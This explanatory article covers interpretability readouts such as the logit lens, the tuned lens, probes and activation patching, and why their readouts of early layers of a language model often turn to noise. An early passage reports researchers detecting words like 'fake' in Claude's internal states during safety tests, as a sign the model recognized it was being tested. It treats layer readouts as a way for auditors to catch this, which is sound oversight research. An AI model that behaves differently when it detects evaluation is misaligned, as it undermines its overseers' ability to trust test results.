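# Why interpretability readouts degrade at some layers of a language model, and what that reveals

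## How a language model's layers are read

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. A large language model computes its output in stages called layers, usually several dozen of them. After each layer, the state of the computation is a set of lists of numbers, which anyone with access to the model can copy. A readout is any method that turns these numbers into something a person can interpret, such as a ranked list of words. Researchers take readouts layer by layer to follow a computation from beginning to end. The readouts often show recognizable concepts at the middle layers but noise at the early ones.

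Anyone who relies on these methods needs to know why readouts from early layers are noisy. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) read the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models during safety tests. They sometimes found words such as *fake* and *fictional*, which they took as a sign that the model had recognized it was being tested. If an auditor finds no such word at an early layer, the model may not have recognized the test by that layer, or the readout may have missed it.

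### The residual stream

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2). It passes these vectors through its layers, and each layer returns a vector of the same length for every token. Northeastern University's course page *Week 1* draws the result as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell holds a vector, and a readout starts from one or more cells.

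Two components do the work inside a layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the text. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list the retrieval of facts among its usual functions. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, so that at any token position

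$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_{\ell+1}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_{\ell+1}$ is everything that the next layer adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

Whatever layer 10 writes into the residual stream is therefore still there at layer 30, unless a layer in between cancels it. One layer can pass its results to the next only through the stream. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a commentary Anthropic requested on the work of Gurnee and colleagues, argues from this that a model which reasons in several steps must keep its intermediate results somewhere in the stream. This is the main reason to expect a readout of the stream to find anything interesting.

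Models differ in their number of layers, so it helps to give a layer's position as a percentage of the way from the first layer to the last. Gurnee and colleagues sample 25 evenly spaced layers and renumber them from 0 to 100, so their "layer 58" is a little past the middle of any model.

### From the last vector to a prediction

After the last layer, the model turns a vector into a prediction of the next token in three steps. First, the final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. Next, the unembedding, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary, gives every token a score called a logit. To compute the logit, the model multiplies the token's row by the vector entry by entry and adds up the results, so the logit is high when the vector points in the row's direction. Finally, the softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each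 result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. A token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Nothing in these operations requires the vector to come from the last layer. Vectors from every layer have the same length, so the unembedding will accept any of them. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and found that many of the intermediate results made sense. The method became known as the logit lens:

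$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Northeastern University's illustration shows the top word for "Miles Davis plays the" changing from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet" across the model's layers.

The last vector in the running sum is $h_\ell$ plus the outputs of all the layers after $\ell$. The logit lens omits those outputs, so it treats the later layers as adding nothing. Ignoring normalization, the final score for "trumpet" is a sum of contributions from every layer, and the lens gives the subtotal at layer $\ell$. This subtotal is close to the total near the end of the model, where few contributions are missing, but almost all of them are missing near the beginning.

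A subtotal can still be informative, but only if the early layers use the same directions as the late ones. The unembedding assigns "trumpet" one direction, and training fits that direction to the last layer. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but have each layer first rotate the vector in some arbitrary way. The logit lens would then show gibberish, even though no information would be lost. Real models do not seem to do this wholesale, and *interpreting GPT* suggests why: a layer that only adds to the stream leaves the existing directions unchanged by default, and the usual training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over a few big ones. This makes shared directions plausible but does not guarantee them at any given layer. The reviewer of the Anthropic paper, who had more theory and evidence, still found it surprising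 that applying the unembedding to a middle layer works as well as it does.

### One prompt, followed through the layers

*R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post proposing a new readout, includes the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" in its test set. The next word should be "red". To get there by reasoning, the model has to work out that the fourth planet is Mars and then recall the color of Mars. "Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, which makes it an intermediate concept. Such concepts are a good test of a readout because a method cannot find them by echoing the input or guessing the output.

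At the first layer, the vector at the final word, "is", encodes little more than that word. Over the next layers, attention should bring in information from the rest of the phrase, and the readout might include words like "color" or "planet". "Mars" should then top the list around the middle of the model, followed by "red" in later layers. In the last layers, "red" should remain at the top as the predicted next token.

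The order of these steps matters when judging whether a readout has failed. A model cannot look up the fourth planet before it has combined "fourth", "planet" and "Sun", so even a perfect readout would not show "Mars" at the very first layers. It is hard to say at which layer "Mars" should start to appear.

In practice, the logit lens recovers only the later part of this process. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a two-step prompt that had the same intermediate and answer. They found that it showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but below layer 58 on their scale it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

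### Probes and patching

The logit lens is restricted to the directions that the unembedding happens to use. A probe has no such restriction. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some labelled property from the vectors of one layer. For the example above, one would write several hundred riddles whose answers are Mars, Venus or Jupiter, record the vector at the chosen layer for each, and fit

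$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

so that the output $\hat{y}$ names the right planet, with $g$ usually a softmax. The test is whether the probe also succeeds on riddles that it has not seen. If it does, the planet is recoverable from that layer, along whatever direction the training found. A probe of this form is called linear; others insert further processing between the vector and the label, and can then pick up less direct traces.

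A probe can recover a property from a layer even if the model doesn't use that property. As Barez and colleagues point out, a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can also succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property. Finding out what the model uses requires intervening in its processing.

Activation patching does that by copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "the color of the planet third from the Sun is", where the answer should be "blue", and saves the vector at one layer and token position. The researcher then runs the original prompt, inserts the saved vector at the same layer and the corresponding position, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer moves from "red" towards "blue", the vector contained information about the planet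 or its color that the later layers use. The result applies only to that layer and position. A patch that changes nothing is weaker evidence, since the model may have the same information elsewhere.

Researchers can also swap a single direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

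The logit lens estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at this layer, a probe tests what an outside observer could recover from the layer, and patching tests what the model goes on to use. Because these methods measure different things, a probe may find the planet at a layer where the logit lens shows only fragments. A clean readout also doesn't establish whether the model uses the information for a given task. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The word "Spanish" had been visible in the readout for both tasks they tested, but the swap changed the model's behavior in only one. The model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

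### Rank, KL divergence and perplexity

The simplest standard measure of a readout is rank, a token's place when the vocabulary is sorted by score. In GPT-2, ranks run from 1, the highest score, to 50,257. A rank of 8 for "Mars" would count as finding the concept for most purposes. Researchers often set a threshold, such as the top ten, and count how many intermediate concepts clear it. Gurnee and colleagues credit a lens if the concept clears the threshold at any layer, whereas the R-lens post scores each layer separately and averages the scores, which rewards a method for finding the concept early and continuing to find it in later layers.

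Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two whole probability distributions, here usually the model's final prediction $p$ and a lens's output $q$ at some layer:

$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $p$ favors. If the model's final prediction is 80 percent "red" and 20 percent "orange", and the lens gives 40 and 60 percent, the divergence is 0.33 with natural logarithms. Swapping the roles of the two distributions gives 0.38. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and nostalgebraist later conceded that an early description of GPT-2's predictions as "jumping" away from the input had relied too heavily on treating it as a distance.

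Perplexity measures how well the model, or the lens, predicts the next tokens in a text, and lower values are better. To calculate it, one averages the natural logarithms of the probabilities given to the correct tokens, reverses the sign and raises $e$ to the result. A predictor that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

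Perplexity measures how well a lens predicts the real text, and KL divergence measures how closely it matches the model's final prediction. A lens that ranks "Mars" first at a middle layer of the Mars prompt shows the concept the reader was looking for, but it scores badly on both because the final prediction is "red". In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, their Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers with their average effect on the output, diverged further from the model's final prediction than the logit lens did through most of the network, yet it recovered more intermediate concepts on all six sets of test prompts.

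### Three explanations of early failure

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why readouts of early layers are so often noise, and more than one may be true of the same model.

One explanation for poor readouts at early layers is coordinate mismatch, meaning that these layers already hold the concept but store it along a different direction from the one the unembedding reads. Researchers designed the tuned lens, which adds a fitted correction for each layer to the logit lens, to fix this problem.

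Another explanation is that the early layers are still combining word fragments and words into phrases and have not yet computed anything like "Mars" in any coordinates.

The remaining explanation is that the reading method itself breaks down when the vector is far from the output, because its errors grow with the number of layers between them. The R-lens post proposes this explanation for the Jacobian lens, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) treats it mathematically as a bias of approximation.

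## Where the logit lens fails in depth, and in what ways

The logit lens fails at different depths in different models, and it fails in several ways. Some bad readouts consist of unrelated fragments, some repeat the input, and some favor the same tokens regardless of the input. An explanation of failure in early layers has to account for all of this variation.

### GPT-2: brief nonsense, then a rough guess

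In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the logit lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract as input. In the very early layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. Some tokens skipped a stage.

Many of the wrong predictions were plausible: after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" at earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" at later ones. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top, and the later layers mostly reordered the leading candidates.

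The input token dropped from the top of the logit lens's ranking immediately after the first layer, although nostalgebraist had expected the top tokens to shift gradually from the input to the output across the layers. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, which is high for an irrelevant token but far below where a reader would look.

### GPT-Neo: nothing readable before layer 21

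In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models, including GPT-Neo, a family from the research group EleutherAI. Arora, commenting on the results in a discussion of GPT-Neo's oddities, described the lens as decent on GPT-2 models of various sizes but "basically useless" on the other family. Nostalgebraist's remedy was to keep the model's last layer and skip only the layers before it:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)))$$

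Here $F_L(h_\ell)$ is what the last layer, $L$, adds when it receives the vector from layer $\ell$ directly.

Accounts differ on how well the logit lens works on GPT-Neo when the last layer is included. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a post about a small GPT-Neo model, took nostalgebraist's notebook as evidence that it does work. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found this remedy only partly successful. When they gave GPT-Neo-2.7B an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the lens produced no interpretable prediction before layer 21 of 32, about two-thirds of the model's depth. Their tuned lens produced readable predictions at earlier layers.

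### Claude Sonnet 4.5: fragments past the halfway point

Much larger and more recent models show the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on six prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the planet prompt, the logit lens gave word fragments below layer 58 (on their scale of 0 to 100), and occasionally the unrelated word "general". In part of that range, the Jacobian lens showed "color".

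The logit lens did worse on two other prompts, one containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and the other a face drawn in keyboard characters. Its readouts were largely noise until the last few layers, where all three lenses converge on the next token. The Jacobian lens's readouts showed a coherent series of concepts on both prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so the prompts alone can't show how common the failure is. But their broader comparisons are consistent with these examples. Between layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens begins to recover intermediate concepts, while the logit lens mostly does not. The logit lens starts to recover them from about layer 62. Below layer 33, none of the three lenses gives meaningful readouts.

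From layer 38 to layer 58 of Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens misses concepts that another method can read from the residual stream. It also fails in the first third of the model, but there the stream may not hold any such concepts.

### Noise

A readout is noise if its top tokens have no apparent connection to the text or the answer, such as "Garland" in GPT-2 and "valea" in Sonnet 4.5.

If the highest score at an early layer were an accident, it would nearly always go to a rare token, and fragments such as "vah" and "valea" fit that description. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, sorted the vocabularies of four open models by how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent account for 35 to 40 percent of the text but 98 percent of a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's.

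Noisy output from the logit lens suggests that the layer's vector is poorly aligned with the directions the unembedding reads. The layer may store its content along other directions, as in nostalgebraist's imaginary model that rotates the vector at every layer, or it may not yet have computed anything that a single word could name. Noise is the least informative kind of failure because telling these causes apart takes a second method, such as the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5.

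### An echo of the input

Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top token was often the input token itself. On "Miles Davis plays the", for example, the lens would show "the" at the last position in layer after layer, with no sign of an instrument.

The logit lens can easily echo the input token, because that token's starting vector stays in the residual stream until some layer cancels it. In models like GPT-2, which use the same matrix to look up starting vectors and to score the output, a token's starting vector tends to give that same token a high score. The echo should last until the layers have added enough in other directions to outweigh it.

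An echo of the input token is therefore evidence against a wholesale change of coordinates. If the early layers had rotated the entire stream, the unembedding could not decode the input token either. More likely, these layers have not yet written a strong prediction in the directions the unembedding reads. They may still have written a weak one, so it's worth checking the tokens ranked just below the echo.

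Sharing a matrix can't be the whole cause, because GPT-2 shares one and loses the echo after a single layer. Even in GPT-2, some tokens last longer than others. In *interpreting GPT*, the rank of the word "plasma" at its first appearance in a text stayed strikingly high in the layers that followed. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT", in the first mention of GPT in another passage, were not preserved in the same way.

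### A constant bias toward some tokens

A lens can also be biased toward certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this by comparing the average probability that the lens gave each token, over a large sample of text, with the average from the model's final output. A lens whose early-layer predictions were uncertain, or wrong about individual words, could still pass this test if it gave common tokens such as "the" about as much probability on average as the model does.

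The logit lens failed the test badly. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the lens's average prediction and the model's average output was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the bias lasted until the end of the network. At 4 bits, the average probability the lens gives a typical token in the model's output is about one-sixteenth of what it should be. The same measure is only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from one family that differ about 75-fold in size.

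The lens's bias matters because people tend to read the sequence of readouts as a record of the model revising its beliefs. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational forecaster's beliefs should not drift in a direction anyone can predict. Someone who knew which tokens the lens underrates at early layers could predict that their probabilities would rise later. Some of the change from layer to layer therefore comes from the bias shrinking and has nothing to do with the text.

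A constant bias has a simple possible cause. Suppose that the vector at some layer is the sum of a part $h$ that depends on the text and a part $c$ that is always the same. Ignoring normalization, its scores are

$$W_U(h + c) = W_U h + W_U c$$

and the second term raises or lowers the same tokens every time. The lens may also be missing a constant that it ought to include. If the later layers add some fixed vector on average, then by leaving out those layers the lens leaves out that vector too, as Belrose and colleagues point out. In either case, adding or subtracting one fixed vector would correct the error, with no need to rotate anything or to suppose that content is missing.

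GPT-Neo contains a large constant of this type. A commenter on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reported that the starting vectors of the model's tokens have an average length of 11.4, while their mean has a length of 11. The part that distinguishes one token from another is then only about 3 units long. The average cosine similarity between tokens was 0.93, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Subtracting the mean reduced it to 0.0024. The measurement comes from a small GPT-Neo, and the 2.7-billion-parameter version may differ. But an offset of this size would push every early readout toward the same tokens until some layer removed it. If the last layer removes part of the offset, that would help explain why keeping the last layer improves the lens.

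The figure of 4 to 5 bits does not prove that the whole bias is constant, because pure noise would also score badly by spreading probability over thousands of tokens that the model hardly ever uses. If the model's average output matches the Wikipedia frequencies from Gupta and colleagues, a lens that gave all 50,257 tokens equal probability would have a bias of roughly 4 bits or more. Separating constant bias from noise requires checking whether the lens favors the same tokens on unrelated texts.

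### How the depth of failure varies

Where the logit lens fails depends more on model family than on size. GPT-2 small and OPT-125M have almost the same number of parameters, but the logit lens returns the input token through more than half of OPT-125M's layers and gives readable output early in GPT-2 small. The post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the Jacobian lens's median rank for the target tokens at early layers of GPT-2 small never got much below 400, while the logit lens ranked them in the single or low double digits. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the logit lens was the weaker method at the depths where the two differed.

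Within one model, the depth at which the correct answer appears in the readout also depends on the prompt. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. At the second occurrence, the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from the previous sentence. Barez and colleagues report that when a 12-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, the correct continuation, C, may enter the top 20 at layer 6 and then climb steadily, but with more complicated patterns the probabilities can stay almost flat until the last few layers. A late answer may reflect when the model computes it rather than a fault in the lens.

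Models that take images as well as text vary even more. In a vision-language model, a separate network, the vision encoder, turns image patches into vectors, which pass through a language model's layers as if they were tokens. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, applied the logit lens to these visual tokens in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The tokens covering a plate decoded to nothing informative in the early layers, and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name was already the top word in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later.

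These three objects were hand-picked, but they show that a readout can succeed at the very start of a language model. One likely reason is that the vision encoder has already processed the image before a patch of a hat enters the first layer, whereas a word fragment enters with no context.

The top word can also understate what the lens has detected. Veikherman and colleagues checked whether the correct color outranked the other colors, whatever its rank in the full vocabulary. A classifier trained on these comparisons scored 0.97 for color in LLaVA, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the highest probability the lens gave to the color's name scored 0.79. Some of the gap may come from the first classifier having a separate score from every layer, while the second had a single number. But both used the same logit-lens projection, so the ranking held information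 that the color's probability alone did not.

Veikherman and colleagues made these comparisons at each layer and found no depth at which visual information generally becomes readable. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, evidence for an object's material was strong from the early layers, while evidence for its color and identity rose sharply only near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for the object's identity grew more gradually. Any fixed definition of "early layers" will therefore misclassify some cases. For example, ignoring the first third of every model would discard good readouts of the bowl but keep layers where the planet prompt gives only fragments.

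## The view that early layers use different coordinates

On this view, an early layer that the logit lens decodes to "valea" may already hold the right concept, but along a direction the unembedding doesn't read. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each layer can store a concept along any direction the next layers can use, and only the last few layers have to match the unembedding.

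### A two-token example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, "Paris" and "Rome", and a residual stream two numbers wide. The unembedding direction is (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome, so the score for Paris is the first number in the residual vector and the score for Rome is the second. But an early layer stores Paris as (0, 3) and Rome as (−3, 0).

Ignoring normalization, the logit lens gives the Paris state a score of 0 for Paris and 3 for Rome, which the softmax turns into a probability for Rome of

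$$\frac{e^3}{e^0 + e^3} \approx 0.95$$

The Rome state scores −3 for Paris and 0 for Rome, which also gives Rome a probability of 0.95. The lens therefore ranks Rome far above Paris whichever city the layer has stored. Anyone looking only at the lens would conclude that the layer has a fixed bias and no information about the city, although a probe could tell the two states apart perfectly.

Rotating the states a quarter turn clockwise, from (x, y) to (y, −x), corrects both readings. The state (0, 3) becomes (3, 0), which the unembedding decodes as Paris with probability 0.95, and (−3, 0) becomes (0, 3), which it decodes as Rome with the same probability. Adding a constant vector could not correct both readings, because Rome scores 3 points above Paris in both states. A constant would change that gap equally, so the two readings would stay identical to each other.

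Coordinates can differ by more than a rotation. The documentation for *Tuned Lens*, a software package from the research groups FAR and EleutherAI, describes a model's representations as "rotated, shifted, or stretched" from layer to layer.

### Constant offsets

A shift is the easiest mismatch to correct. The logit lens leaves out the later layers' average output, so the unembedding can receive a vector unlike any it received in training. The resulting scores may be meaningless even if the layer's content is in the right directions.

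In the two-token model, suppose that the later layers always add (5, 0), and that the early layer stores Paris as (−2, 0) and Rome as (−5, 3). The logit lens reads both states as Rome. Adding (5, 0) to each gives (3, 0) and (0, 3), and both readings are correct. Belrose and colleagues make this repair by learning a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

### Outlier dimensions

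Stretching matters most in a few coordinates of the stream, called outlier dimensions, which have far larger values or variance than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called them "rogue dimensions". They found that in the last layer of XLNet, an early language model, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

Outliers disturb the logit lens through the final normalization, which divides the vector by its overall size. If 767 coordinates have values of about 1 and one has a value of 1,000, the normalization divides by about 36 instead of 1. If the ordinary coordinates put one token's score 3.6 above another's, that gap shrinks to 0.1. The ranking then depends mainly on the weight each token's row of the unembedding gives the outlier, which favors the same tokens on every text.

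In many models, the outlier is gone by the last layer, so the unembedding rarely receives it in training and doesn't learn to handle it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced extreme values through models from the Llama and Qwen families. In each model, one or two components near the start inject the values, which persist until components near the end add similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 layers injects the outliers and layer 31 cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, they last from layer 7 until the final two of 36 layers. When the logit lens is applied to a layer before the cancellation, it passes these values to the unembedding.

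However, these outliers cannot explain most early failures. Sun and colleagues found them at only a few tokens in each text, so they should not garble the readout at an ordinary word, such as the last word of the Mars prompt. They also persist through the middle layers, where readouts often improve. Outliers like XLNet's, which are large on average across tokens, could distort readouts at more tokens.

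Researchers cannot predict which coordinates will be outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and found that the runs had none of their three largest outlier coordinates in common. At least this part of a model's coordinate system depends on chance during training, so researchers have to measure it in each model.

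Large coordinates are not necessarily important. Timkey and van Schijndel measured the similarity of random pairs of tokens and found that one to five coordinates dominated the result, especially in later layers. But these were not the coordinates that most changed the model's predictions when set to zero one at a time. Rescaling every coordinate to the same mean and variance made the similarity scores match human judgments of word similarity more closely.

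### Gradual drift

Rotations are harder to detect than outliers because they involve many coordinates at once. Belrose and colleagues looked for them by comparing covariance matrices. A layer's covariance matrix records, for every pair of coordinates, how strongly the two rise and fall together across many tokens. To compare layers, they treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity:

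$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

In the two-token example with the quarter turn, going from Rome to Paris raises both of the early layer's coordinates by 3. In the coordinates that the unembedding uses, one rises as the other falls. The similarity between the covariance matrices in the two coordinate systems is exactly zero, even though the states carry the same information.

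In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. After removing them, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance changes smoothly through the model, with matrices becoming less similar the more layers separate them. The last layer's covariance often differs sharply even from that of the layers just before it. Both findings fit the view well because they place the early layers furthest from the coordinates that the unembedding uses.

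However, drift in the covariance does not prove rotation, because the covariance also changes when a layer leaves existing content alone and writes new content in new directions. The measurement shows that the logit lens applies the unembedding to vectors structured differently from those the unembedding normally receives, but it does not show that the early vectors contain the answer.

### The tuned lens

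The tuned lens corrects for shifts, stretches and rotations together. It passes the layer's vector through an affine map, which multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant, and then applies the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch, and the bias vector $b_\ell$ can shift. Together they form the translator for layer $\ell$. In the two-token example with the quarter turn, the right translator is

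$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each layer gets a single translator, which has to work for every text. To fit it, Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final prediction $p$ and the lens's output:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p \parallel \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))\big]$$

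Training starts from the identity map, which returns every vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens and departs from it only as far as this lowers the training loss. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on eight GPUs.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the true next token. A lens trained to predict the true token could learn things that the model has not learned. If the model wrongly continued the Mars prompt with "blue", training on the true text would push the lens toward "red", perhaps by using information that the model does not use. The tuned lens would instead learn to show "blue", which is what someone studying the model wants to see.

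A drawback of training the tuned lens to match the model's final answer is that an ideal lens would show "red" at a layer where the model is still processing "Mars". Barez and colleagues therefore describe the tuned lens as a method for finding what the model is likely to predict, rather than what it is computing.

The translator also uses the model's unembedding instead of training a new one for each layer. In the largest GPT-2, whose vectors have 1,600 numbers, the matrix $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million entries, while each new unembedding would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings took much longer to train and often ended with worse perplexity.

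### Why one matrix might be enough

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) partly explains why a single matrix could stand in for many of a transformer's layers, even though the layers are not linear. In a 12-layer model built like GPT-2 small, about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives, whatever the text.

If this were true of everything a layer adds, each layer would turn $h$ into $h + Mh$ for some fixed matrix $M$, and the remaining layers would reduce to one product of matrices:

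$$h_L = (I + M_L)\cdots(I + M_{\ell+1})\,h_\ell$$

A translator could learn this product and decode any layer perfectly if every layer followed its fixed map exactly, but about a quarter of each layer's output does not follow the map. An early vector still has more layers to pass through than a late one, so the part that a translator cannot reproduce can build up more.

### How well the tuned lens works

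Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. It had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and far less bias toward particular tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the comparison on Mamba and RWKV, which use a form of recurrence in place of ordinary attention but still have a residual stream. The tuned lens again had lower perplexity at every layer.

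Translators also work on layers and models they weren't trained on. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a sample of general text, the translators' outputs diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than those of translators trained on Vicuna itself. On chat conversations, the difference was not significant. Fine-tuning had apparently left the coordinates almost unchanged.

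"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" applied the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to another layer and measured the increase in prediction loss, called the transfer penalty. The penalty was small between neighboring layers, and across all pairs it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices. Translators therefore transfer poorly mostly between layers whose covariances differ, as expected if they correct for changes in covariance across layers. The penalty was also higher when a translator was trained on a layer with the two outlier dimensions and tested on one without them than in the reverse case.

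### The causal test

A lens can match the model's output by relying on features that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this using causal basis extraction, which first searches for the direction in a layer's vector that matters most to the tuned lens. To measure how much a direction matters, they replace the vector's component along it with the average value over a large sample of text, and compute the KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after. They use the average instead of zero because zero may be an unusual value. The procedure then searches for the most influential direction perpendicular to those already found, and repeats this step until it has a ranked list.

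The researchers then erased each direction from the model's own vector at that layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final prediction. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. However, even the directions that barely affected the lens had some effect on the model.

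A second experiment, on Pythia 160M, tested whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to changes in a layer's vector. The researchers took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the vector's components along them with those from an unrelated text. They compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's predictions. These changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

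These results are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions the model uses. They are less informative about early layers, because the correlation of 0.89 was measured three quarters of the way through a 24-layer model, and agreement in the second experiment was weakest at the early layers.

### How the geometry of prediction changes with depth

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) uses tuned lenses to find where in a layer's vector the information about the next token lies. It trains lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and extracts from each translator's matrix the directions in the layer's vector where the translator makes the largest corrections. It then measures how closely these directions align between neighboring layers, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular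 sets of directions to 1 for identical ones.

In all eight models, the alignment rises, levels off and then falls. During the rise, over about the first fifth of the layers, the tuned lens ranks the model's final token first at 20 to 35 percent of positions, compared with about 1 percent for the logit lens. Over roughly the next three fifths, the directions stay nearly constant. The tuned lens's rate climbs to about 56 percent, while the logit lens's rate stays between 3 and 10 percent. In the last fifth, the directions turn toward the ones the unembedding reads, and the logit lens's rate jumps to 30 to 50 percent. Deeper models mostly have a longer middle phase.

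For about four fifths of these models' depth, a linear map recovers predictions that the logit lens almost entirely misses. This is probably the strongest evidence that early layers use different coordinates, although Lombardo and colleagues note that their account of what each phase does is based on correlations.

The success at the first layer is less impressive than it looks, because much of next-token prediction requires only the current token. For example, "States" is a reasonable guess after "United" in any context. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for small sets of parameters that could reproduce such predictions with nearly all the other parameters set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough regardless of the model's size, and they were concentrated in the first layer's MLP.

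Chang and Bergen also found that the first layer sharply rotates the vectors away from the current token's representation and toward a prediction of the next token. This is a real change of coordinates, and it fits the finding that GPT-2's input token disappears from the logit lens output after one layer. But it also means that a tuned lens at layer 1 can score well by recovering the tokens that usually follow the current one, even if the layer has not combined "fourth", "planet" and "Sun".

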